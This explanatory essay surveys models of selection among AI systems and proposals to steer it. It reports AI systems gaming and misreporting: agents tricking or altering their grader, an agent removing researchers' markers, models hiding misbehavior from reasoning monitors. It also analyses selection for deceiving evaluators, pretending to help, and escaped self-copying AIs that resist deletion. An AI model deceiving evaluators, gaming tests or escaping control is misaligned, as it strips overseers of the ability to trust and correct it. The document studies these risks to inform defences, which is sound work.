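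Delusional conversations are better documented than spreading personas. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. The researchers chose these users because of the harm, so the figure doesn't apply to typical conversations. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examined ideas that spread among AI agents and found some of the same themes, including consciousness and the model as a carrier of memory.

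### Evidence that safety pays

HH lasted only a few days because users objected to it, which supports the critics' view of domestication. People had liked it in the trial, when they couldn't see how it treated others. The same reader of Lopez's post observed that flattery is less appealing once people know everyone gets it. OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

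Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that companies are racing toward better alignment. He says that newer models score better on alignment tests and that companies need good alignment tools to release models quickly. The scores are reassuring only if the tests cover the right traits, and HH had also done well on most of OpenAI's tests.

Courts and regulators also put pressure on AI companies. US law prohibits deceptive sales practices. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. After the parents of a California teenager who died by suicide sued in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It has since started searching conversations for signs of self-harm and can alert parents. OpenAI also refused to let El and Zou train one of its models on election material, though they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media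 engagement.

It is unclear whether safer models win customers. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been stronger. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

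By January 2026, almost everyone had moved from GPT-4o to newer models. That is weak evidence that users prefer safety, because OpenAI chose the default and restricted access to GPT-4o. Market shares are also hard to interpret, because models that differ in safety also differ in price, capability and reach. In October 2026, most people who downloaded open-weight models chose versions with their safeguards intact. This is somewhat better evidence, because anyone could download either version.

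### When customers can protect themselves

In the earlier example, careless assistants spread 10% faster than careful ones unless users dropped enough of them. How many customers leave in time depends on the type of harm. Suppose that a careless assistant harms a share h of its customers, and that a share s of those notice the harm, trace it to the assistant and leave before they choose again. Its growth relative to a careful assistant is then

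1.1 × (1 − hs),

and it loses ground if this is below 1. The table assumes one harmful failure for every five customers and uses invented values of s.

| Type of harm | Share of cases in which the customer leaves in time | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as code that doesn't run | 100% | 0.88 |
| Hidden, such as a plausible false claim | 25% | 1.05 |
| Delayed, such as slowly growing dependence | 10% | 1.08 |
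| Falls on someone other than the customer | 0% | 1.10 |

The careless assistant does equal damage in every row, but customers drive it out of the market only in the first. Independent testing can expose hidden defects, and studies that follow users for months can detect delayed harm. Neither helps much when the harm falls on people other than the customer. A shop whose AI invents silicone watch cases has reason to renew its subscription unless refunds and fines cost more than the extra sales bring in.

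## 2026: mathematical models of selection among AI systems

The watch-case example used invented growth rates that stayed the same however the AIs or their customers changed. In models published in 2026, fitness depends on what people do and on what the AIs become. These models come close to the formal model Cowen had asked Hendrycks for, in which people do the selecting. Harris considers AIs that design their own successors. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when AIs that need people's help will evolve to help people in return.

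### AIs that design their successors

In Harris's model, programs form a tree that branches forever, in which each program branches into the successors it might design. A program's code determines which successors it proposes, but people control how much computing power its descendants get, and this amount is the program's fitness. The tree never leads back to an earlier program, whereas a DNA mutation can undo an earlier mutation.

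A program with high fitness may still design poor successors, so Harris measures success over the long run. Start with one unit of a program, and let Z(t) be the amount of its descendants t generations later. Each generation multiplies this amount by the descendants' average fitness. The lineage exponent is the value that

Z(t)^(1/t)

approaches as t grows, which is the lineage's average growth factor per generation. (Some lineages never settle on one value, and Harris then works with upper and lower limits.)

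Suppose one lineage has a fitness of 2 for ten generations and 1 afterward, while a rival has a fitness of 1.5 throughout. After ten generations the first lineage is about 18 times as large, but its exponent (its long-run growth factor per generation) is 1, and the rival overtakes it in generation 18. A program's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, since the ancestor's lineage includes all of the program's descendants. Over time, branches with lower exponents therefore shrink to a negligible share of the population.

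Fitness can still fall. In a tree with a single branch, every program designs exactly one successor. If each successor is half as fit as its parent, average fitness falls toward zero, because each program in turn makes up the whole population and there are no variants to select among. In the Price equation, the selection term is then always zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole decline. Harris finds it odd that a capable AI would keep designing worse ones, but he notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step toward a better design.

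### When fitness reaches its maximum

To rule out such a decline, Harris adds a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original, and all its descendants are further copies.

Suppose that η is 10% and that the AIs can design programs with a fitness as close to 2 as they like, but no higher. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation and never turn into anything else. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs above 1.9 have a fitness of at most 2, and at least 10% of their offspring are locked copies, so the rest grow by a factor of at most 1.8. The locked copies above 1.9 therefore eventually make up almost the whole population. The same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2,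 so average fitness must approach 2.

The weaker condition that every program has some chance of a successor at least as fit as itself isn't enough, because average fitness can then go up and down forever. The result also needs a ceiling on fitness. Without one, a new AI might be so fit that its descendants far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and many of those descendants could be useless.

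The maximum is only the best that these particular AIs can reach, judged by whatever standard people use to allocate computing power. If that standard is a good measure of usefulness, locking is good for people. Even then, high average fitness doesn't guarantee safety. Harris gives the example of a world in which a single bad AI causes a catastrophe even though nearly all the others are excellent.

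### Why selection favors deception

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the AI. He assumes that successors inherit the two separately and that any level of one can occur with any level of the other.

Suppose ability can add at most 1.2 to fitness and deception at most 0.3, for a maximum of 1.5. Under locking, average fitness approaches 1.5, which is possible only if the average contributions of ability and deception both approach their maximums. The size of the reward for deception doesn't matter in the long run. If deception could add only 0.01, selection would still push it to its maximum, though probably much more slowly.

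The proof depends on deceptive AIs gaining more computing power than honest ones. If evaluators caught deceptive AIs often enough to leave them with less, honesty would score highest on the second part of fitness, and the same proof would show that selection favors honesty. In practice, ability and deception may also not be independent, since an AI that is better at its job may be better at deceiving people.

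Harris suggests that basing AIs' reproduction on objective tests could remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators, though he acknowledges that AIs could still exploit flaws in the tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its researchers' markers got past an automated check, so taking people out of the evaluation is only a partial remedy.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* simulates selection among AI models when the test used to select them is imperfect. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. Models that score well contribute more to the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm. When score and value were unrelated, about 35% of beliefs ended up deceptive, compared with the 25% expected at the start, while none did when the two matched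 perfectly. With a correlation of 0.8, about 10% of beliefs start out deceptive, and some of these can still spread to every model.

Stronger selection made the simulated population settle sooner but hardly changed its final state. At intermediate settings, 19% to 21% of beliefs ended up deceptive regardless of how strict the selection was. Deception fell significantly, without a loss in test scores, only when evaluators improved, the tests kept changing and mutation supplied new beliefs. The beliefs are random numbers, so the percentages can't be applied to real models, but they illustrate why selecting more strictly with a flawed test doesn't solve the problem of deception.

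Harris lists several omissions in his model. Its AIs don't communicate or form coalitions, and they don't adapt their designs to what rivals or people are doing. People never change their rule for allocating computing power in response to the AIs. The model's tree structure also can't represent merging, although users of open-weight models regularly merge them.

### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao, of MIT's business school, start from Butler's conjecture that machines will treat people kindly because the machines depend on them. They find that dependence alone isn't enough to ensure this. If helpful AIs make people richer, and people spend some of the money on new data centers, every lineage can use those data centers, including lineages that never helped anyone. The lineage that did the work of helping then shares the benefit with its competitors.

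A helpful lineage needs some advantage of its own, and Lo and Zhao find that shared failures can provide one. Copies of a model have the same parameters and often the same infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. If people prefer to restore the AIs that have helped them, helpfulness works like insurance, putting the lineage at a disadvantage in normal times but making it more likely to be restored after a disaster.

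In the model, each generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting from a few months to a year. An AI instance, which is a fixed amount of computing power, either provides a service to people or puts everything into its own replication. Lo and Zhao call these choices aligned and self-directed, and both words describe behavior, not motives. A lineage passes on a, the share of its instances that act in the aligned way. The other quantities are:

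- p, the chance that a shock hits all instances in a generation
- c, the fraction of its resources that an aligned instance gives up
- s, the chance that people restore an aligned instance after a shock (they restore a self-directed one with chance 1 − s)
- r = 2s − 1, the difference between those two chances
- k, the lineage's ability to restore its own instances, as a fraction of people's ability to restore them

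If people offer only restoration, a lineage's growth in a normal generation is proportional to 1 − ca. In a shock it is proportional to 1 − s + k + ra. Growth compounds over generations, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p log(1 − s + k + ra) + (1 − p) log(1 − ca).

This is highest where its derivative with respect to a is zero:

pr / (1 − s + k + ra) = (1 − p)c / (1 − ca).

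Multiplying out and solving for a gives

a = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)k/r.

Selection favors no alignment if the result is negative and full alignment if it is above 1. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge, p/c, is the value of the insurance, which rises with the risk of a shock and falls with the premium. Leakage is the incentive lost because people also rescue some instances that didn't help them. Substitution is the incentive lost because the lineage can rescue itself.

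Take a shock probability of 0.02, an alignment cost of 0.05 and a targeting accuracy of 0.9, which makes r equal to 0.8:

| AIs' restoration capacity as a share of people's | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favored aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 12% | 0% | 28% |
| 10% | 40% | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| 20% | 40% | 12% | 25% | 3% |
| 23% or more | 40% | 12% | 28% or more | 0% |

AIs therefore lose any reason to help long before they can do without people. Even if AIs can't restore themselves at all, selection favors alignment only if people target accurately. With these values of p and c, it favors no alignment if s is below about 0.78.

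A comparison of three lineages that can't restore themselves, over 100 generations with two shocks, shows how alignment can act as insurance. A lineage in which 28% of instances are aligned grows more slowly than a fully self-directed one in normal generations, and 98 of these would leave it about a quarter of the size. But its survival rate in each shock is 3.2 times as high, so it finishes 2.6 times as large. A fully aligned lineage loses more ground in normal generations than its protection makes up for, and it finishes about half the size of the self-directed one.

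### When the insurance works

This result holds only if the copies share the same risk. A companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, gives a simple example. In 80% of generations, only copies that complete their task leave successors. In the other 20%, only copies that follow a rule of conduct instead leave successors. A lineage that always completes its tasks dies out in the first generation that rewards following the rule. The lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time instead of 80%. If each copy faced its own customer, and the customers judged independently, the copies would not all fail together, and always completing the task would be best.

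The copies also have to act differently from one another. Lo and Zhao show that if all instances in a lineage make the same choice in each generation, the lineage can't mix the two behaviors, so selection favors either full alignment or none. In the example above it favors none, because the fully aligned lineage lost to the self-directed one. The assumption that copies act differently may be the weakest in Lo and Zhao's analysis, because copies of one AI model often respond alike to the same situation.

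Besides rescuing helpful AIs after a disaster, people can give them extra resources in normal times. If B is this reward as a fraction of an instance's normal earnings, selection favors full alignment whenever rB is at least c. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's rewards in place of relatedness. With the numbers above, a reward of 6.25% would be enough, even if every copy acted alike. Ordinary payment for good behavior could therefore be far more effective than selective rescue, at least where the customer is the one who benefits.

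### How the incentive can disappear

AIs may evolve to need people less. If a lineage can spend resources on its own backup systems, selection favors whichever protects it more for the same resources, backup systems or alignment with people, and the switch is sudden. In the example, an aligned instance gives up 5% of its resources and gains protection worth 80% of people's restoration capacity. Once spending 5% on backup systems gives more protection than alignment does, alignment drops straight to zero.

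Growth in numbers can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose that the AIs' own capacity is 5% of what people can offer each instance. The favored share is then about 22%. If the number of AIs grows fivefold and people's total capacity stays the same, each instance can expect only a fifth as much help. The AIs' relative capacity rises to 25%, and selection no longer favors any alignment. Later shocks may bring the numbers down and restore the incentive. It disappears for good if the AI population can keep growing without human help. (This assumes that help must be divided among instances. A software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one.)

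People may also stop working out which AIs deserve help, since doing so takes time and money and everyone benefits from the result. Lo and Zhao consider a population in which some people choose carefully which AIs to help and others help at random. If both groups benefit equally, the careful group spends the time and money for no extra benefit and shrinks. In the example with AIs that can't restore themselves, about 69% of people would have to choose with 90% accuracy before selection favored any alignment. Careful choice can survive if the people who make it get enough extra benefit, but only once enough people take part.

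Lo and Zhao treat careful targeting as an inherited trait, so this part of the model runs over human generations. That is a strange way to describe customers and governments. A government could pay inspectors out of taxes, so that nobody could avoid paying. The free-rider problem is still real, and it could arise much faster than in the model because people can stop checking AIs within a generation.

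### Enough alignment for AI, too little for people

Even if selection favors some alignment, it may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects increase as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to this increase, the aligned share must be at least

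harm / (help + harm),

where help and harm are the effects of one unit of each activity. If the two are equally strong, half of all AI activity must be aligned, and the example never gets above 28%. If help is three times as strong as harm, 25% is enough.

Below the required share, the outcome depends on whether AIs can restore themselves. If they can't, shocks destroy more AIs as the human population shrinks, and the harm AIs do declines before people die out. So Butler was right in a limited sense, because complete dependence on people keeps AIs from wiping them out even when it doesn't make the AIs kind. This protection doesn't apply when AIs can grow without people.

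Between these cases, the outcome can depend on luck. More people can provide more restoration, which raises alignment, which helps the human population grow. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, 52% had alignment reach the required share within ten human generations. In the two runs that Lo and Zhao show in detail, people did well in the run with five shocks in the first human generation and badly in the run with one, because the extra shocks slowed the growth of the AI population.

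### Penalties that favor appearances

People can also restrict AIs that behave badly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that exchange will stop protecting people as AI becomes far more capable, and that alignment will then last only if misaligned variants reliably face sanctions. Lo and Zhao's results suggest that these sanctions need careful design.

The model includes four types of AI. A self-directed AI accepts the risk of a penalty, a compliant one helps people, a third type only pretends to help, and a fourth spreads through channels that people don't control. In the example, helping reduces growth by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping human control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the self-directed and compliant AIs, but they never catch a pretender. The table shows how fast each type grows relative to an unpenalized self-directed AI.

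| Growth lost by AIs judged self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't deter self-directed AIs, and a stronger one hurts compliant AIs too much because evaluators sometimes punish them by mistake. If evaluators never punished a compliant AI, a severe penalty would do no harm in this example. But if pretending to help took less effort than helping, no penalty could make compliance the best strategy.

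The upper limit depends heavily on the assumption that pretenders always fool evaluators. If evaluators caught some of them, a severe penalty would hurt those pretenders too. The model therefore supports improving evaluation more than it supports keeping penalties mild.

Alignment that depends on penalties can also fade once the penalties stop. If people then help all AIs equally, and helping people lowers an AI's fitness by 5%, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations without shocks. When people still target their help, the change can be much slower. In three such simulations, AI populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to approach the aligned share that selection favored. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is several centuries, and technology would probably have changed beyond recognition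 long before then.

### Learning is faster than selection

AIs that learn or redesign themselves would change much sooner. Another companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compares three kinds of evolution after a change in the environment. At first, only one individual in 10,000 has the behavior that now works best. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the loss in growth. If the others also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement, it takes 22 generations. If they also try one variant of themselves per generation, it takes about six.

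This speed is useful only if the evaluator has the right target. If the target is wrong, the AIs approach it just as fast, and faster still when they try more variants. In the model, selection eventually corrects the mistake, because real results determine which individuals reproduce and a few had the right behavior from the start. The correction may be very slow if the evaluator is only slightly wrong. It would not happen if the evaluator also decided which individuals reproduce, as Harris assumes people do.

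Brennan and colleagues find that an AI that has learned from people when to put a rule ahead of its task can lose this habit if later training rewards only finished tasks. The loss takes longer if the AI had more experience with people, provided it remembers all of it. Their proof covers an idealized learner that counts its rewards, and they tested the idea only on small neural networks, so large language models may behave differently.

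### Who controls fitness

Harris and Lo and Zhao give people very different amounts of control:

| | Harris | Lo and Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| What people decide | How much computing power each AI's descendants get | Which AIs get help, rewards or penalties |
| What else affects reproduction | Whether an AI manages to produce a successor | Shocks, and the AIs' own resources |
| What AIs pass on | A design that may change completely in one generation | A tendency to help people, and in one version a capacity for self-repair |
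| Whether people change in response | No | Yes, in their numbers and their willingness to target |
| How selection can turn against people | They reward AIs that deceive them | They reward the wrong AIs, or AIs stop needing their help |

Harris's model is a breeder scenario in which AIs design their own successors. People fully control which AIs reproduce, but can still get a bad result because they don't control what the successors are like. Lo and Zhao's model moves toward the ecosystem scenario as AIs become able to restore themselves. Boudry's reply that people remain the breeders is therefore a good answer to part of Lo and Zhao's argument, but not to Harris's result about deception.

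Lo and Zhao distinguish their work from earlier models of an AI race, such as one that Han and colleagues published in 2020, in which developers compete under safety regulation. Race models describe selection among companies' strategies. A full account would need to include selection among AI systems as well, since a company that pays for careful evaluation could lose to one that doesn't, leaving no one to do the targeting.

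### What researchers could measure

Some of these quantities are within reach. Developers could estimate the cost of alignment by running the same system with and without a helpful behavior and comparing the computing power or income it gives up. They could estimate targeting accuracy by having evaluators judge AIs whose behavior is already known. Lo and Zhao give a formula that combines two sources of error. If an institution rewards 95% of the AIs it judges aligned and 5% of the others, but misjudges one AI in ten, its overall accuracy is

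0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

In the earlier example, accuracy of 0.86 instead of 0.9 would lower the favored aligned share from 28% to 21%.

Tests such as *RepliBench* give some idea of whether AIs could restore themselves, though a success rate on practice tasks isn't the same as a share of people's restoration capacity. The chance of a shock is harder to estimate, and Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that would wipe out every copy nobody restored. The effect of AI on human population growth is harder still to estimate. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) presents a related model of mutual benefit that has the same problem, since its main variables don't yet correspond to anything researchers can measure.

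Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. With no rewards in normal times, and AIs that couldn't restore themselves, selection favored the share of aligned AIs that people need in only 2.4% of combinations. A reward of 20% raised this to 36%. When Lo and Zhao chose more favorable ranges for shocks, costs, accuracy and the required share together, the figure was 99.7%, even without rewards. These percentages show how much the conclusion depends on guessed values. They are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows how likely the values are.

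For Harris's model, researchers could ask an AI to design many successors and count how often it produces a faithful copy. They could also show evaluators pairs of equally capable AIs, one honest and one deceptive, and record which gets more computing power. The covariance in the Price equation may be the easiest quantity to estimate, because estimating it doesn't require a theory of shocks or a forecast of human population growth. A developer would only need to measure some trait, such as honesty, in each candidate version and record which versions it used as the basis for later ones.

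## Proposals to limit or steer selection among AIs

Selection among AIs depends on who can copy them, how much the copies vary and which versions people reward, and policy could change any of these. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that if competition would by default eliminate the kinds of minds people value, only a singleton (a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level) could reliably prevent it.

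### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom first considers preventing harmful variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop accidental changes when a digital mind copies itself. But minds also change as they learn, add abilities and combine with others, and nobody could predict all the results. A society would have to ban experiments and reorganization to rule out every harmful change, and he thinks such a "fossilized" world would be bad in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would willingly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

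Bostrom therefore prefers to change which minds succeed. A government could ban uploads from outsourcing their mental functions, but a ban would prevent a lot of useful work. It could instead tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that stay conscious and keep their interests. Outsourcing would then continue where it was most productive. He doubts that voluntary spending would be enough, because even if a million people want such minds to exist in the distant future, each knows that one person's contribution makes almost no difference.

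A country with this tax grows more slowly than one that lets the most productive agents take over. The tax might work well domestically and still become harder and harder to keep because of competition with other countries. A government that expected this might drop the tax long before any other country pulled ahead.

Even an agreement among most countries could fail. Suppose countries with 90% of the world's wealth join and grow at 4% a year, while the holdouts grow at 5%. The holdouts catch up after about 230 years. If AI speeds up growth, so that members grow at 20% and holdouts at 30%, the holdouts catch up in 27 years.

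Members of a partial agreement could try to keep holdouts from overtaking them by refusing to sell them advanced chips or by taxing their exports. If this slows the holdouts' growth more than staying out speeds it up, the members keep their lead. A partial agreement can therefore last as long as its members control something that outsiders need. Few countries can make advanced AI chips today, so Bostrom's conclusion is probably too strong for now, though it would be more convincing if every country could make its own.

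A singleton might also be worse than the competition it replaced. Bostrom says it could be a world dictatorship, as well as a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code. With no rivals, a bad singleton could last indefinitely. In 2023 Hendrycks similarly warned that advanced AI built in the 1960s would have absorbed that decade's prejudices and might have made them permanent.

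Bostrom partly answers this worry by arguing that a singleton could leave most of life alone, allow experiments and step in only when something threatened its basic rules. But he also expects better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to create, and these tools would help a dictator stay in power.

### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom's concern about equal votes and basic incomes for digital minds is also a reason to limit how fast those minds reproduce. If a million people equally share a budget of $20 billion a year, each gets $20,000. If 10,000 digital minds join them and double in number every month, each share falls below $500 within a year. A government could cap the number of copies, or make anyone who creates a copy pay for its upkeep.

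A cap on the number of AI minds would still leave them competing for permits. If the government auctioned the permits, the minds that earned the most would win them, and selection would keep favoring nonstop work. Allocating them by lottery would remove most of that pressure but make the economy less productive.

To avoid the problem of claims, Hendrycks advises against building AIs that can suffer. He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread. This policy is reasonable if AIs have no interests of their own, but it could permit great harm to any that do.

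*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of robots that reproduce, proposes that they do so only in special centers. Staff could count the robots, limit daily production and test each robot before release. They could also halt evolution by shutting the centers down. This rule would be fairly easy to enforce for robots, which need factories, but much harder for software, since anyone with a model's parameters and a suitable computer can run another copy.

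Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want centralized human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They want this because they think AIs will evolve to get around any weaker control.

Rana and Singh propose something narrower. They would judge an AI agent partly by whether it can become a lineage, using the five properties described earlier. Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of every change to an agent's instructions, memory, tools and added parameters, and of any merges. They could release an agent only if it met certain conditions:

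- It can't rent cloud computers on its own or deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant carries a digital signature, and the developer can revoke it.
- It runs in a sandbox, and someone independent logs its riskiest actions.
- It has passed shutdown tests, including in unfamiliar situations.

One example is Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory during one long run. A test before release would miss those changes, so developers would have to repeat the test.

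Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but their conditions are mostly yes-or-no rules. A measure from epidemiology might work. Let R be the average number of further copies that each copy makes without human approval. If R is below 1, the copying dies out, and each original copy leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies, including itself, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the population can keep growing until it runs out of computers. Developers could estimate R in a sandbox, although copying might be easier or harder on the real internet.

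### Selection for resistance to control

Defenders can lower R by deleting copies, but this favors copies that are hard to delete, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI escape. Defenders delete 80% of copies before they can reproduce, and each remaining copy makes three more. R is then 0.6, and the outbreak ends after about 1,500 new copies. But suppose one new copy in 10,000 has an inheritable change that lets it avoid deletion half the time. There is about a 14% chance that such a copy appears before the outbreak ends. Its R is 1.5, so its descendants will keep spreading under the same defense unless they die out by luck while still rare.

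If the defenders deleted 95% of copies instead of 80%, the chance that a resistant copy would appear would fall below 2%. If they caught the escape when there were ten copies, the chance would be about 0.15%. The comparison with antibiotics is therefore a good reason to act early and thoroughly.

Using two independent defenses at once would also help. If a copy needed a separate one-in-10,000 change to get past each defense, only one in 100 million would have both changes. Doctors combine several drugs to treat HIV for the same reason. But this protection depends on the changes being random. An AI that could study the defenses and redesign itself might make both changes deliberately.

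Boudry accepts that feral AIs would be very hard to eliminate completely, noting that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated. But he expects defenders to keep adapting, as they have with computer viruses. He thinks the contest between defenders and feral AIs would end in disaster only if a single AI improved so quickly that it won permanently before anyone could respond, which he finds very implausible.

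His argument depends on how fast each side moves. If copies triple every day and defenders need a week to respond to a new variant, the number of copies will have grown about 2,200-fold by then. Defenders with good AI of their own could respond much sooner, but they would also have to get their fixes onto other people's computers, which often takes longer than writing them.

### Limits on variation

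Signed copies would limit variation, because a computer could refuse to run any version that a developer hadn't approved. Hendrycks also suggests limiting how AIs can behave, such as with an "artificial conscience", a separate module that checks each action an AI is considering and blocks the immoral ones. He wants researchers to use AIs to help inspect the inner workings of other AIs and remove any that have dangerous plans.

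He doesn't expect either measure to be reliable. For instance, an AI might honestly believe that a harmful plan is safe, so a test of its honesty wouldn't reveal the danger, and selection could favor such AIs because they pass.

Hendrycks recommends using several imperfect safeguards together, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. If each of three checks misses 10% of dangerous AIs and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous AI in 1,000 gets past all three. Selection can gradually undo this advantage, because developers build new versions from the AIs that passed, and those versions can inherit whatever got the few dangerous ones through. Changing the checks between generations would make this harder.

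### Changing what people reward

Hendrycks also proposes giving AIs better motivations. An AI could simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote, and follow the result. If people thought utilitarianism 40% likely to be right, it would get 40% of the delegates. This should make one narrow goal less likely to crowd out everything else, though these AIs would still have to compete with AIs that pursue a single goal.

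For that reason he also wants institutions that remove the advantage of selfish behavior. In what he calls an AI Leviathan, many AIs with different aims would work with people to stop any one AI from seizing power. He compares this to human groups banding together against would-be tyrants. The Leviathan would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs colluded against people.

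The mathematical models of 2026 include two other ways to decide which AIs spread. Harris proposes using automatic tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, and capping the fitness an AI can gain. Lo and Zhao propose that people direct repairs and extra resources to AIs that have benefited them. People can consider a wider range of benefits than automatic tests, which cover only what somebody has found a way to score, but people are easier to fool.

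AIs already try to game tests. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI with about 1,200 agents. The agents spent much of their effort working out how their grader operated and trying to trick or alter it, and roughly 700 joined the break-in at Hugging Face. In an earlier experiment, researchers penalized models for misbehavior that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehavior and kept doing it.

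Rewards for helpful AIs could go wrong in the same way if an AI only seems to help. A lineage could also split into many agents and collect the same reward several times. To prevent that, people would need to know which agents are related, so the lineage records that Rana and Singh want would also help here.

Alignment that people enforce by controlling AI reproduction can fade once that control ends, so the rewards should be in place by then. Lo and Zhao warn that if the rewards start later, helpful AIs will have become rarer and may take a long time to recover.

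People must also remain able to judge AIs without relying on them. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that people who stay independent of AI have 30% fewer children in normal times but are the only people who have any when AI systems fail. Selection then favors an independent share of people equal to the chance of failure in a generation divided by 30%. If that chance is 6%, the share is 20%, but in one of their examples at least 40% must be independent to keep AIs compliant. Human generations are an odd unit of time for this problem, but companies face a similar choice every year, because paying staff who can work without AI becomes harder to justify as AI becomes more reliable.

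### Rules that bear on replication in December 2026

Few existing rules deal with selection directly. Rana and Singh observe that current frameworks mostly cover things like a system's intended use, its abilities and human oversight. Such rules can miss the moment when a single product becomes a population of agents that persist, change and compete.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to limiting or steering selection among AIs. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not limit how an AI may replicate.

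A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. China's 2024 AI safety framework warns about AI that replicates itself and acquires outside resources, but the framework is not legally binding. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which might eventually cover copying.

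Some companies cover self-replication by AI models in their own safety rules, which they can weaken at any time. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and keep copies of themselves running on rented hardware. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed autonomous replication as a subject for further research, without the firm safeguards it required for biological and cyber risks.

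AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors could check lineage records, but none of these steps requires companies to keep them.

Antitrust law may discourage developers from agreeing on stricter limits. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. A promise not to release self-copying agents would probably be easier to defend in court than a promise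 to slow down, because it would hardly affect what customers can buy. A government could also avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself.

### Open-weight models already released

Most of these proposals work best before a model is released. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it, so only measures that affect its users, its hosts or the computers it runs on can still work.

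| Measure | How people or AIs could get around it | Effect on open-weight models already released |
|---|---|---|
| Central approval of every copy | Copying in secret, or in countries outside the agreement | Very little on private copies |
| Lineage records and release thresholds | Leaving changes out of the records | Only where websites or cloud companies insist on them |
| Signed, revocable copies | Removing the signature check | None, unless the hardware checks signatures |
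| Objective tests | Exploiting flaws in the tests | Some, if buyers or websites use the results |
| Rewards for beneficial AIs | Pretending to help | Some, where owners want the reward |
| Taxes and liability for harm | Hiding who runs the system | Considerable, where authorities can find the owner |
| Identity checks for renting computers | Using home or hijacked computers | Considerable for large models, little for small ones |

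Hugging Face could require lineage records for new uploads, including new versions of old models. The rule would cover many future descendants of models that are already public, though users who objected could share their models elsewhere.

Controls on computing power would reach more AIs, including models that nobody can withdraw, because every model needs a machine to run on. Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to agents that have no identifiable owner. Small models would escape this rule, since they can run on home computers. But a small model spreading by itself would still have to get onto other people's machines, which ordinary computer security can make harder.
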